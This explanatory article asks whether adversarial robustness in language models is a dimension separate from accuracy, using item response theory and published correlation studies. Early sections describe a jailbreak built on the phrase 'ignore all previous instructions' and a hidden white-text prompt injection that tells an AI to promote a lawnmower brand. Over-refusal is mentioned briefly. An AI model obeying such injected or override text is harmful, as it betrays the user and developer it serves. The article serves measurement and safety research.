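# Is adversarial robustness a separate dimension from accuracy in language models?

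## What does it mean for robustness to be separate from accuracy?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's standard accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered questions it answers correctly. Other tests measure adversarial robustness, which is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when somebody chooses inputs to make it fail.

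Accuracy tests and robustness tests each produce a ranking of models. If the two rankings are mostly the same, robustness could be just one more sign of a generally good model, and a buyer could estimate it largely from accuracy scores. If not, robustness needs its own tests.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, equates accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with worst-case performance. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly does well on average, even if an opponent can find the other five every time. In practice nobody can try every possible input, so a robustness score measures how a model did against a particular list of attacks.

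### Three kinds of attack

What counts as the worst case depends on what the attacker wants. One school maths problem is enough to show the main possibilities. It comes from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, an account by the developer of ChatGPT of how its models should behave. A rectangular garden is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. What are its dimensions? (5 metres by 8.)

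A tester could misspell a few words of the problem, rephrase it, or add a sentence about the gardener's twelve rose bushes. The answer is still 5 by 8, and a model with good perturbation robustness still gives it. Researchers measure this by running the same benchmark with and without the changes and comparing the scores. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) does this with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and reports the relative drop in accuracy, so a model that goes from 80% correct to 60% has lost a quarter of its accuracy.

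Jailbreak robustness is a model's ability to keep following its rules when users try to make it break them. In OpenAI's example, a developer has set the model up as a maths tutor that gives hints but never the full solution, and a student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. In more serious jailbreaks, users try to get things like weapons instructions. In both cases, the model may well be able to answer, and the test is whether it withholds the answer.

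In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. Suppose the student uploads the worksheet as a file, and whoever made the file has added a line in white text telling any AI that reads it to recommend a certain brand of lawnmower. The student never sees the line. A model that is robust to prompt injection treats the line as part of the worksheet and continues with the maths. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes a case where the malicious instructions are on a website. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. They call this attack "indirect" prompt injection because, in their usage, a user can also inject a prompt directly. Here, "prompt injection" always means the indirect kind.

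OpenAI trains its models to prioritize instructions from system messages first, then the developer, then the user, then tools such as a web browser. So the model should follow the developer's rule over the student's demand, and it should ignore a command in a fetched web page that conflicts with an instruction from any of the other sources.

Some writers group all of these attacks together. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, defines the attacker's options as changes that preserve an input's meaning, and lists both rewording and prompt injection as examples. Rewording fits that definition, but prompt injection doesn't, because an injected command is meant to add meaning. The chapter then treats each type of change as a separate dimension of the attack space. This seems right, since there is no obvious reason why a model that copes with typos should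 also ignore injected commands.

The usual measure of robustness to jailbreaks and injections is the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks judged to have elicited undesirable behaviour, so a lower rate means a more robust model. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model. The rate depends on which judge the testers use, which harmful goals they pick, and how many tries they allow per goal.

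A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones is called over-refusal. To catch it, Stanford AIMS Lab recommends including harmless requests in any robustness test.

### What a latent dimension is

Psychologists have argued for a century about how many abilities lie behind a set of test scores, and researchers who study language models have borrowed their tools. People who score above average on one cognitive test, such as verbal reasoning, tend to score above average on others, such as numerical reasoning. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* calls this pattern one of the most replicated findings in psychology. Researchers can't observe an ability like verbal reasoning directly. They see that some answers rise and fall together from person to person, and infer an unobserved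 trait that would explain it, called a latent dimension or factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman extracted a single factor common to all the tests and called it *g*.

The SAT, an American college admissions test, shows how hard it can be to say whether there is one dimension or two. It has a reading and writing section and a maths section. The *SAT Suite of Assessments Administration Report* gives an average correlation of 0.84 between the two section scores for the 37,688 Connecticut students who took the test in spring 2019. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score exactly determines the other, and 0 that they have no linear relation. The 0.84 is an underestimate, because luck and tiredness add noise to both scores, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The report's corrected figure is 0.90.

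So a single number per student would capture most of what the test measures, yet the SAT reports two section scores as well as a total. A decent argument for reporting them is that the section scores contain information beyond *g*, not just noise. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* describes a study in which Coyle, Purcell, Snyder and Kochunov statistically removed *g* from scores on the SAT and the ACT, a rival test, and checked whether what remained predicted scores on a separate battery of tests. The remaining maths scores went with higher maths ability (an average standardised coefficient of 0.29) and lower verbal ability (−0.32), while the remaining verbal scores went with higher verbal ability (0.29).

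Test makers also check the opposite, that one dimension is enough. The College Board's *Digital SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2024) describes fitting a model that ties all 40 maths questions to one factor and measuring how far its predictions depart from the real answers. An error index below 0.05 counts as a good fit and anything up to 0.08 as acceptable. The College Board runs the same check separately on the 50 reading and writing questions. These checks test whether one factor is enough for each section, but they can't show that the two sections measure different things.

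A factor also need not correspond to anything inside the test-taker's head. *The Role of Non-Cognitive Factors in the SAT Remains Unclear* favours a theory in which *g* is only an index. On this theory, there is no general ability, and scores correlate because different tests draw on overlapping mental processes. The same caution applies to any factor that researchers extract from language models' scores.

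### Correlation across a panel of models

To carry this over to AI, put models in place of students. The set of models that a researcher tests is the panel. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, set out a simple version of the procedure, using 26 chat models and 12 ordinary benchmarks:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column so that hard and easy benchmarks count alike.
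2. Find the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most. Statisticians call this the first principal component, and it gives each model one general capability score.
3. Correlate that score, across models, with the results of a safety test. Ren and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the models: 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse, 0 no relation.

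Before the last step, they convert attack success rates into the share of attacks that failed, so a higher number always means a safer model. The conversion is easy to miss when comparing studies. Without it, a positive correlation between accuracy and *attack success* means that more accurate models are less robust.

Judging whether a correlation between accuracy and a robustness test is high or low requires a point of comparison. Ren and colleagues note that SAT and ACT maths scores correlate at about 0.82, and that pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks correlate at 0.675 on average across their chat models. They treat anything below 0.4 as low, though that cut-off is a judgment call. Since two capability benchmarks typically correlate at around 0.675, a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and a robustness test would hardly show that robustness is separate from accuracy.

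### No correlation, a trade-off, or different abilities

People who call robustness "separate" from accuracy may mean any of the following:

- **No correlation:** across a panel, knowing a model's accuracy doesn't help to predict its robustness.
- **Trade-off:** within one model, raising accuracy lowers robustness, or the other way round.
- **Different abilities:** whatever makes a model accurate is distinct from whatever makes it robust.

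These are easy to confuse, but none of them implies another. Suppose five developers each test a model, train it further and test it again. The figures are invented.

| Model | Accuracy before | Attacks resisted before | Accuracy after | Attacks resisted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 53% | 75% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 63% | 45% |
| C | 70% | 60% | 73% | 65% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 83% | 85% |
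| E | 90% | 50% | 93% | 55% |

Across the five models in the table, the correlation between accuracy and robustness is exactly zero both before and after the extra training. The training raised every model's accuracy by 3 points and its robustness by 5, so there was no trade-off. Adding the same amount to every model's accuracy, or to every model's robustness, doesn't change the correlation, so it would also have stayed at zero if the training had lowered each model's accuracy by 3 points. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show whether the training raised both or raised robustness while lowering accuracy.

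A trade-off can also exist where the correlation is positive. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, give the example of speed and accuracy: faster people tend to be more accurate, but any one person makes more mistakes when hurrying. *Repeated Measures Correlation* reports data from 11 people who each did four blocks of 288 visual search trials. Within individuals, speed and accuracy correlated at −0.41. Language models could follow the same pattern. Well-funded developers might produce models that are both more accurate and more robust, while each developer still has to give up some accuracy to gain more robustness.

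Vassilev and colleagues picture the trade-off as a frontier, the outer edge of the combinations of accuracy and robustness that a given system can achieve. At the frontier, a gain in one requires a loss in the other. A developer whose system is inside the frontier can improve both, as all five developers in the table did. So even if the trade-off at the frontier is real, it might not show up in the models people use.

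Two abilities can be different even when their scores are highly correlated. SAT section scores correlate at 0.84, and most people would still call reading and algebra different abilities. A low correlation also isn't enough to show that two abilities are different. Stanford AIMS Lab writes that a low correlation "means adversarial robustness is genuinely a distinct dimension of model capability". If the measurements are sound, "distinct dimension" is a fair description of how the scores vary, but the correlation doesn't show that the dimension is a capability. One developer may simply have trained its model to refuse more than another did, which could produce the same scores.

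Kievit and colleagues cite simulations in which every member of a population varies over time along two, three or four dimensions, yet a one-factor model adequately fits the differences *between* members. The number of dimensions found in a panel of models therefore describes how the models differ from one another, and the inner workings of any single model may be quite different. To study what happens within an individual, they recommend changing one thing and checking whether the other changes too. Language model researchers can do this more easily than psychologists because they can copy a model, retrain the copy and compare it with the original.

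In the invented table, the correlation is 0 across all five models but 1 without models A and E. With few models, a correlation can depend almost entirely on which ones a researcher happened to include. Averaging each model's two starting scores puts model E second of the five, at 70%, although half of all attacks on it succeed and only model B resists fewer. Stanford AIMS Lab warns against blended scores for this reason.

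### What would favour one dimension, and what two

Under the one-dimension hypothesis, a single number per model explains its results on both ordinary and adversarial tests, apart from noise. Accuracy and robustness should then correlate about as strongly as two accuracy benchmarks do. A second number per model should not help predict how the model will do on attacks that weren't used to estimate the numbers.

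The two-dimension hypothesis predicts a correlation clearly below that level. It also predicts that models that resist one set of jailbreaks better than their accuracy would suggest will resist a different set better than expected too, just as leftover maths scores predicted maths ability on another test. Without this second finding, a low correlation is weak evidence, because a robustness test that measured nothing would also have a low correlation with accuracy.

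Robustness is a single dimension only if scores on different robustness tests correlate, so that models that withstand altered questions also tend to withstand jailbreaks and injected commands. If they don't, there could be three or four dimensions instead of two, or one kind of robustness could belong to the same dimension as accuracy while another is separate.

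## How can a statistical model separate two abilities?

Suppose a language model answers 80% of ordinary questions correctly but resists only 30% of jailbreaks. The gap alone doesn't show whether the jailbreaks test a separate ability or are a harder test of the same one, as calculus is harder than arithmetic. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, describes this problem.

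To tell whether robustness and accuracy are separate abilities, a researcher has to account for the difficulty of each question and then check whether one ability per language model is enough to explain the results. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that do this. Psychometricians developed it for exams, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Item Response Theory* that most large international school surveys, including PISA, use it.

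### One ability

IRT starts from a grid of results with a row for each language model and a column for each question. *AI Measurement Science*, the Stanford textbook on measuring AI systems, calls this grid the response matrix (Truong and Koyejo, 2025). In the simplest case, each cell holds a 1 for success (a correct answer or a resisted attack) or a 0 for failure.

The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, gives the probability of a 1 in any cell:

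P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- **θ** (theta) is the language model's ability.
- **b** is the question's difficulty, which is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%.
- **a** is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.
- **σ** is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 0.50, 3 into 0.95 and −3 into 0.05.

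If a question has difficulty 1 and discrimination 1.5, a language model with ability 0 has an 18% chance of answering it correctly, and one with ability 2 has an 82% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.3, the chances would be 43% and 57%, and we would learn very little from the question about which model is better.

The Stanford AIMS Lab applies the same formula to attacks, with θ as the model's robustness and b as the attack's strength. Nearly every language model resists an attack with a very low b, so a test of only such attacks can't rank the robust models.

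The simpler Rasch model gives every question the same discrimination. This is hard to defend for safety tests, because Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark they studied. The richer three-parameter model (3PL) adds a minimum probability of a correct answer, to account for lucky guesses. This would be about 25% on a multiple-choice question with four options.

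Ability has no natural zero or unit. Stanford University's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, explains that researchers using the 2PL set both by convention, usually by giving abilities an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 2 therefore means two standard deviations above the average for the researcher's chosen population of language models, not twice as able as 1. Similarly, a language model with a robustness of 1 and an accuracy of 1 isn't necessarily as robust as it is accurate.

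### Two abilities

Stanford AIMS Lab extends the formula by giving each language model two abilities:

P(success) = σ(a_std·θ_std + a_adv·θ_adv − β)

Here θ_std is ability on standard questions and θ_adv is adversarial robustness. Each question has two loadings, a_std and a_adv, which set how much each ability counts towards success on it. Like b, β represents the question's difficulty, and a higher value means a harder question. The two are on different scales, since β equals a times b when there is only one ability.

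An ordinary question should have a large a_std and an a_adv near zero. An adversarial question should have a large a_adv, and its a_std may be small or moderate. Consider two invented language models, A with abilities (2, −1) and B with abilities (0, 1), where the first number is standard ability. With β at 0, their chances of success are:

| Question | Model A (2, −1) | Model B (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
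| Standard, loadings (1.5, 0) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial, loadings (0.3, 1.5) | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.66 |

For A on the adversarial question, the sum is 0.3 × 2 + 1.5 × (−1) = −0.9, and σ(−0.9) is 0.29. A is close to perfect on ordinary questions but fails most attacks, while B gets half the ordinary questions wrong but resists most attacks. Their averages are still similar, with B's slightly higher.

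A two-parameter logistic (2PL) model with one ability and positive discriminations cannot produce this table. If B had more of that ability, B would have the better chance on every question, however hard or easy. A second ability is necessary only if the two language models swap places, each having the better chance on some questions. One swap in real results could be luck, so the evidence has to come from many questions on which the same language models swap places in the same direction.

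The formula adds the two contributions, so a surplus of one ability can make up for a shortage of the other. *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, a tutorial, calls this form compensatory and distinguishes it from partially compensatory ones. On the adversarial question above, five extra points of standard ability would offset one lost point of robustness. This assumption is awkward for perturbation robustness, because a language model that can't do algebra will fail the garden problem with typos in it, no matter how well it copes with typos. The assumption is more plausible for jailbreaks, since a language model that can't do algebra can still refuse to help with a weapon. For jailbreaks, the loading on standard ability could even be negative, if greater capability made a language model easier to trick.

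### How researchers fit the model

The researcher sees only the ones and zeros, and looks for the abilities, loadings and difficulties that make those results most probable. This probability is called the likelihood. Suppose a language model gets the standard question in the table right and fails the adversarial one. If its abilities are (2, −1), the chance of that result is 0.95 × 0.71, or 0.68. If they are (0, 1), the chance is 0.50 × 0.18, or 0.09. The result is therefore about seven times as probable with abilities of (2, −1). Two answers are weak evidence, but several hundred can greatly narrow the range of plausible values.

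In real fits the loadings are unknown too. Chen and colleagues describe two ways to proceed. A researcher can solve for every language model's abilities along with everything else, or can assume that abilities follow a bell curve and average over it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did the latter for their multidimensional fits, with a standard algorithm that works roughly like this:

1. Start with a guess at every question's loadings and difficulty.
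2. For each language model, work out how probable each possible combination of abilities is, given its answers and the bell curve.
3. Treat those probabilities as if they were data about the abilities, and re-estimate every question's loadings and difficulty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

Such searches can stop at a solution that isn't the best. Stewart and colleagues, who used a different algorithm, therefore ran each fit from twenty random starting points and kept the solution that best matched the fitted data.

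Multiplying the probabilities of separate answers, as in the example, is valid only if knowing one answer doesn't help you predict another once you know the abilities. Psychometricians call this condition local independence. Stanford University's *Models* gives questions about the same reading passage as a case where it can fail. Sets of attacks seem especially likely to violate it. If fifty jailbreaks wrap different requests in the same role-play story, a language model that has learned to recognise the story may resist all fifty. A two-dimensional fit could then produce a second "ability" that is just familiarity with that story.

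### Why the factor correlation depends on the loadings

The two abilities can correlate across language models. This factor correlation depends partly on how the researcher sets up the fit, so it isn't enough on its own to show whether robustness is separate from accuracy.

Suppose standard ability and robustness are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, and every adversarial question has a loading of 0.8 on standard ability and 1.5 on robustness. Success on those questions then depends on the sum 0.8·θ_std + 1.5·θ_adv. Its variance is 0.8² + 1.5² = 2.89, so its standard deviation is 1.7. We can define a new ability, "attack resistance", as that sum divided by 1.7. It also has a standard deviation of 1, and its correlation with standard ability is 0.8 / 1.7, or 0.47. In this version, the adversarial questions depend on attack resistance alone, with a loading of 1.7.

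Both versions give identical predictions for every language model. For model A, with abilities (2, −1), the original sum is 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1. In the new version, A's attack resistance is 0.1 / 1.7 = 0.059, and multiplying by the loading of 1.7 gives 0.1 again, so the chance of success is 0.52 either way. Because the predictions always match, no amount of data of this kind could show which version is right.

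Two researchers could fit the same data equally well and report different factor correlations, one 0 and the other 0.47. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.4 low, so only the first would count as low. The two researchers would mean slightly different things by "robustness". With a correlation of 0, it is whatever helps a language model resist attacks *apart from* standard ability, while with 0.47 it is the overall tendency to resist them. The 0.47 is the relevant figure for whether accuracy scores predict attack resistance.

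One way to avoid the ambiguity is to report the share of variation on adversarial questions that is associated with standard ability. That share is 22% in both versions, calculated as 0.64 / 2.89 in the first and 0.47 squared in the second.

Chen and colleagues call the general problem rotational indeterminacy. Each language model can be plotted as a point, with one ability on each axis. A researcher can then rotate the axes and adjust the loadings to match without changing the statistical model's predictions, so the data alone can't determine where the axes go.

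**Confirmatory fits** use prior knowledge of which ability each question measures. Before fitting, the researcher records this in a table and sets all other loadings to exactly zero. Rotating the axes would make some of those loadings nonzero, so with a suitable table only one solution remains, and the researcher can estimate the correlation between the factors. To study robustness, one would assign ordinary questions to accuracy and attacks to robustness.

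**Exploratory fits** let every question load on every ability. *A Note on Exploratory Item Factor Analysis by Singular Value Decomposition* (2019) describes the usual procedure of fitting the model and then rotating the axes until as many loadings as possible are close to zero. The rotation can keep the factors uncorrelated or allow them to correlate. According to *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (2020), an exploratory model does not determine whether the factors correlate unless the researcher adds an assumption about the loadings. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fixed the factors as uncorrelated in their exploratory fits, so the zero correlation is an assumption and not evidence that robustness and accuracy are unrelated.

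The confirmatory approach has a weakness too, because it assumes that every adversarial question mixes the abilities in the same proportion. The two versions above matched exactly only because this was true. If half of the adversarial questions had loadings (0, 1.5) and the other half (0.8, 1.5), no single "attack resistance" factor could represent both kinds. A fit that forced them onto one factor would predict worse, and its factor correlation would be a compromise between the values that suit each kind. A researcher can check for this by comparing that fit with a less constrained one.

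Stewart and colleagues ran a confirmatory fit on results from 81 language models on 398 prompts from HarmBench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse. Most are harmful requests without an elaborate jailbreak, and none are accuracy questions, so the fit can't show whether robustness is separate from accuracy. They assigned the prompts to three factors according to what each asks for. The factors for direct harmful requests and for harmful requests set in a longer scenario correlated at 0.785. The factor for requests to reproduce copyrighted text correlated with those two at only 0.451 and 0.603. They suggest this is because whether a language model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text. That seems plausible, and it means that a "refusal" score can partly reflect a lack of knowledge.

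### Choosing the number of dimensions

A statistical model with more dimensions can always fit its own data at least as well as one with fewer. Researchers therefore need a test that doesn't favor a model just for being more flexible.

The most direct test is to hide some of the data, fit the rest, and check how well the fit predicts the hidden data. Stewart and colleagues did this five times, hiding a random 20% of the answers each time. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fit gave to what happened, so lower is better. Since log-loss is hard to picture, the table also converts it into a typical value of p.

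| Fit to HarmBench | Log-loss | Typical p | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension, 2PL | 0.470 | 63% | 32,961 |
| One dimension, 3PL | 0.322 | 72% | 28,001 |
| Two dimensions, exploratory | 0.287 | 75% | 30,421 |
| Ten dimensions, exploratory | 0.284 | 75% | 101,843 |
| Three dimensions, confirmatory | 0.258 | 77% | 22,183 |
| Seven dimensions, confirmatory | 0.255 | 77% | 25,080 |

Adding a second dimension to the 2PL improves its score from 0.470 to 0.287, but adding a guessing floor instead gives about four-fifths of that improvement. The one-dimensional Rasch model scored 0.330, also far better than the one-dimensional 2PL. Since the 2PL can reproduce any Rasch fit by making all its discriminations equal, it must have fitted noise or stopped at a poor solution. Comparing two dimensions only with this weak one-dimensional fit would greatly overstate the case for a second ability.

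Stewart and colleagues made the fairer comparison, between the one-dimensional 3PL and the three-dimensional confirmatory fit. The three-dimensional fit predicted better in all five splits. They also removed the copyright prompts and compared one dimension with two on the remaining prompts. Two dimensions again predicted better every time, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. They note that this doesn't establish that direct requests and requests in a scenario test two distinct things.

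How much a prediction test shows also depends on which data the researcher hides. Stewart and colleagues hid single answers, so each language model's other answers helped to predict them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues hid whole language models, which tests whether the estimated loadings also work for language models that were not used in the fit. This is closer to what a buyer needs to know about a new release, but the test is still lenient if a nearly identical model from the same developer stays in the data.

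The last column shows the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. It scores a fit on the same data that produced it (here, the 80% of answers that Stewart and colleagues didn't hide) and charges for each extra parameter:

BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n the number of observations and L the likelihood. The fit with the lowest BIC is preferred. In the table, the three-dimensional confirmatory fit has a lower BIC than the seven-dimensional one because it matches the data almost as well with 324 fewer parameters.

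BIC adds a penalty of ln(n) for each parameter, but it isn't obvious what to count as n or as a parameter. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues take n to be the number of language models, 134 in this part of their work, so each parameter adds ln(134), or 4.9 points. Stewart and colleagues appear, from their figures, to count single answers, nearly 26,000 of them, so each parameter adds about 10.2 points. Their exploratory fits also give each question a separate difficulty on every dimension, although only one combination of those difficulties affects the prediction. Counting a single difficulty per question would lower the BIC of the two-dimensional exploratory fit by about 4,000 points, and it would then beat the one-dimensional 3PL instead of losing to it.

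In parallel analysis, the researcher calculates how strongly every pair of questions correlates and splits the pattern into separate directions of variation. Each direction has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation it accounts for. Random data produce some large eigenvalues by chance, so the researcher generates random data of the same size and keeps only the directions whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones. Stewart and colleagues ran a version of this on HarmBench. If the results reflected only one ability plus noise, only the largest eigenvalue should have exceeded its random counterpart, but several smaller ones did too.

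These methods can give very different results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed item-level data from safety benchmarks. BIC pointed to two dimensions, predictions for held-out language models were still improving slightly at four, and parallel analysis gave an upper limit of 22. The researchers conclude only that there are at least two dimensions.

Even when every method rejects a single dimension, the dimensions may be almost the same. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted statistical models to 1,000 language models' answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. They assigned science and maths questions to one factor and all other questions to another. The two-factor model predicted withheld answers better than a one-factor model, but the two factors correlated at 0.965. With this much data, a fit can detect a very small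 departure from one dimension.

A small departure from a single dimension can still matter for some purposes. Paquin and Jain calculate that someone who picked 50 language models by overall MMLU score would miss about 22% of the 50 best at science and maths. But if accuracy and robustness correlated at 0.965, few people would call them separate abilities. The size of the factor correlation therefore matters more than whether two dimensions fit better than one.

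### Too few models, too many questions

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that human test data usually include thousands of test-takers, while AI evaluations have many more questions and far fewer test-takers. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) analysed one benchmark with 11,435 questions and 29 language models. A 2PL has two unknowns per question, so they had nearly 23,000 unknowns to estimate from 29 models before discarding any uninformative questions. None of their six benchmarks had more than 82 models.

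Such a fit can go wrong when there are few test-takers. If ten language models take a test, and the best five all pass a question that the other five all fail, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. A perfect split among only ten models could easily be luck, and the fit would then make an ordinary question look extraordinarily informative. With thousands of test-takers, somebody would break the pattern.

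Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how reliable discrimination estimates are by splitting their language models into two random halves and fitting each half separately. They picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, the discrimination of those questions was on average only 28% as high on AdvBench and 38% as high on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests. Adding a prior, an assumption that extreme values are unlikely, reduces this drop by pulling extreme estimates towards more typical values. With priors, the figures rose to 68% and 76%.

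Sometimes the data can't support a given method. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) examines whether eight subject labels in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard question set, match eight distinct abilities. It used 428 questions and 29 language models, so each of the more than 91,000 correlations between pairs of questions was based on at most 29 results. The resulting correlation table was mathematically unusable for confirmatory factor analysis, a close relative of the confirmatory fits above, because any measure of fit would have been invalid.

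More dimensions make the shortage worse, since each one adds a loading for nearly every question. The largest exploratory fit by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had about 25,000 parameters for 134 language models. They preferred to estimate one ability per benchmark first and then look for factors among those few abilities. This approach is more stable, but it assumes that each question measures only its own benchmark's ability. They ran the exploratory fits partly to test that assumption.

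Adding language models helps less if many are near-copies. Paquin and Jain used 1,000 from a public leaderboard, but these included only 869 distinct versions, which reduce to 50 combinations of family and size. When they fitted the statistical model separately to two random halves of the language models, the difficulty estimates correlated at 0.992. Members of the same family could land in both halves, so this high correlation may partly reflect similarity within families. Adding questions measures each language model's abilities more precisely, but a correlation across language models still depends on how many different ones there are.

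### What the textbook's simulation shows

Stanford AIMS Lab says that robustness and accuracy often differ in practice. It cites adversarial filtering, which selects questions that a particular language model gets wrong, as evidence from real systems. It also says that its computer simulation fits a two-dimensional model and shows that adversarial robustness is "a distinct latent dimension from standard accuracy".

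Truong and Koyejo's book prints the code, so readers can check what it does:

1. It creates 80 imaginary language models and draws two abilities for each, from a population in which the abilities correlate at 0.35. A comment beside that number reads "low correlation: robustness != accuracy", where "!=" means "is not equal to".
2. It creates 40 standard questions, with loadings of 0.8 to 2.0 on standard ability and close to zero on robustness.
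3. It creates 40 adversarial questions, with loadings of 0.8 to 2.0 on robustness and 0.1 to 0.5 on standard ability, and makes them somewhat harder on average.
4. It uses the two-ability formula to generate random successes and failures.
5. It plots the abilities from step 1, the average scores, and the loadings from steps 2 and 3.

All the data here are simulated. Truong and Koyejo set the correlation between the two abilities to 0.35, and the two kinds of question separate neatly on the plot because the code gave them different loadings. If they had set the correlation to 0.95, the same code would have shown two abilities that nearly coincide. The simulation illustrates what two weakly correlated abilities would look like, but it isn't evidence that real language models have them.

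The code never fits a two-dimensional model, so it doesn't show that the method can recover two dimensions. The plotted loadings are the ones used to generate the data. A proper recovery test would estimate the loadings from the ones and zeros alone and compare the estimates with the originals. It would also include a run with only one ability, to check that the method doesn't find two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did part of this for their own software, which produced the same loadings as an independent program on artificial data with two factors.

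A recovery test on the textbook's data would also face the ambiguity about factor correlations. Suppose a researcher assigned the standard questions to one factor and the adversarial questions to another, as in a typical confirmatory fit. The adversarial questions depend a little on standard ability, with an average loading of 0.3, and the fit could account for this only by raising the correlation between the factors. Going by the average loadings, the estimate would be about 0.54 instead of 0.35. It would also vary by chance with the sample of models. Even if the researcher could observe the abilities directly, a true correlation of 0.35 would typically produce a sample correlation between about 0.14 and 0.53 with 80 language models.

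## Why do some robustness tests track accuracy and others not?

In 2024, Ren and colleagues correlated eight robustness tests with general capability. The results ranged from almost 1 to about −0.4.

Their capability score captures 70.8% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks used to calculate it. All 26 chat models are open models from 2024 or earlier, such as Llama-3 70B, and are far weaker than today's leading systems. The baseline for comparing the results is 0.675, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks.

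| Test | What the score measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Accuracy on adversarial questions | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE | Accuracy on altered questions | 0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Accuracy on altered questions | 0.458 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Share of attacks that failed | −0.314 |
| TAP | Share of attacks that failed | −0.428 |
| GCG | Share of attacks that failed | −0.284 |
| ImageNet-A (images) | Accuracy on adversarial images | 0.979 |
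| PGD (images) | Accuracy on altered images | −0.418 |

For the two image tests, capability means accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

The tests with altered or adversarial questions all correlate positively with capability, and ANLI's correlation is higher than those of two typical capability benchmarks. The three jailbreak tests correlate negatively, so the more capable chat models tended to resist fewer attacks. Ren and colleagues describe all three correlations as low, although TAP's −0.428 is further from zero than their cut-off of 0.4.

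They also tested 27 base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. The correlations between capability and jailbreak robustness are much stronger in these models: −0.792 for Human Jailbreaks, −0.787 for TAP and −0.615 for GCG. Base models have generally not been trained to refuse, so the more capable ones probably scored as less robust because they gave better answers to harmful requests. It is hard to call jailbreak robustness separate from capability in these models, because capability predicts it about as well as it predicts some capability benchmarks, though in the opposite direction.

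The two image results come from different panels of models. The ImageNet-A panel has 63 ordinary vision models. The PGD panel has 64 models, and 52 of them are versions of four networks, nearly all trained to withstand attacks of various strengths. The gap between 0.979 and −0.418 therefore reflects different models as well as different tests.

### What the test measures before any attack

AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ contain altered questions from GLUE, an older set of language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the unaltered versions of the GLUE tasks they use correlate with capability at 0.617. AdvGLUE's correlation is 0.655, so the alterations did not weaken the relationship with capability. In five of the six tasks, the altered questions correlated with capability more strongly than the originals did, perhaps because harder questions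 better distinguish good models from mediocre ones.

The results for AdvGLUE++ are less clear. Its correlation is lower than GLUE's overall and in five of the six tasks. The exception is recognising whether two questions mean the same thing, where the correlation is 0.742, compared with 0.473 for GLUE. Single-task correlations across 26 models are noisy, so I wouldn't read much into any one of them.

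The three jailbreak tests also have a baseline, because Ren and colleagues sent the same harmful HarmBench requests without a jailbreak. In chat models, the correlation between capability and refusing these requests was −0.182 without a jailbreak and between −0.284 and −0.428 with one. Most of the gap between the perturbation tests and the jailbreak tests was therefore present before any attack. Answering a question correctly takes capability, whereas refusing a harmful request seems to depend more on how the developer trained the model.

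RuLES, which tests whether a model keeps to a stated rule through 14 text scenarios, suggests that the user's intent also affects how closely robustness tracks capability. The correlation between RuLES scores and capability is 0.416 in the straightforward version, 0.235 when the user makes unrelated requests, and 0.161 when the user tries to get the model to break the rule. With only 26 models, though, a difference of this size could be due to chance.

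### Accuracy is part of the score

Perturbation scores also have accuracy built into them. A model can keep a correct answer only if it had one to begin with. If few wrong answers become right by luck, then:

accuracy after the changes = clean accuracy × share of correct answers that survive

Suppose one model has a clean accuracy (accuracy on the unaltered questions) of 90% and another has 60%. If each keeps 80% of its correct answers when a tester adds typos, they score 72% and 48%.

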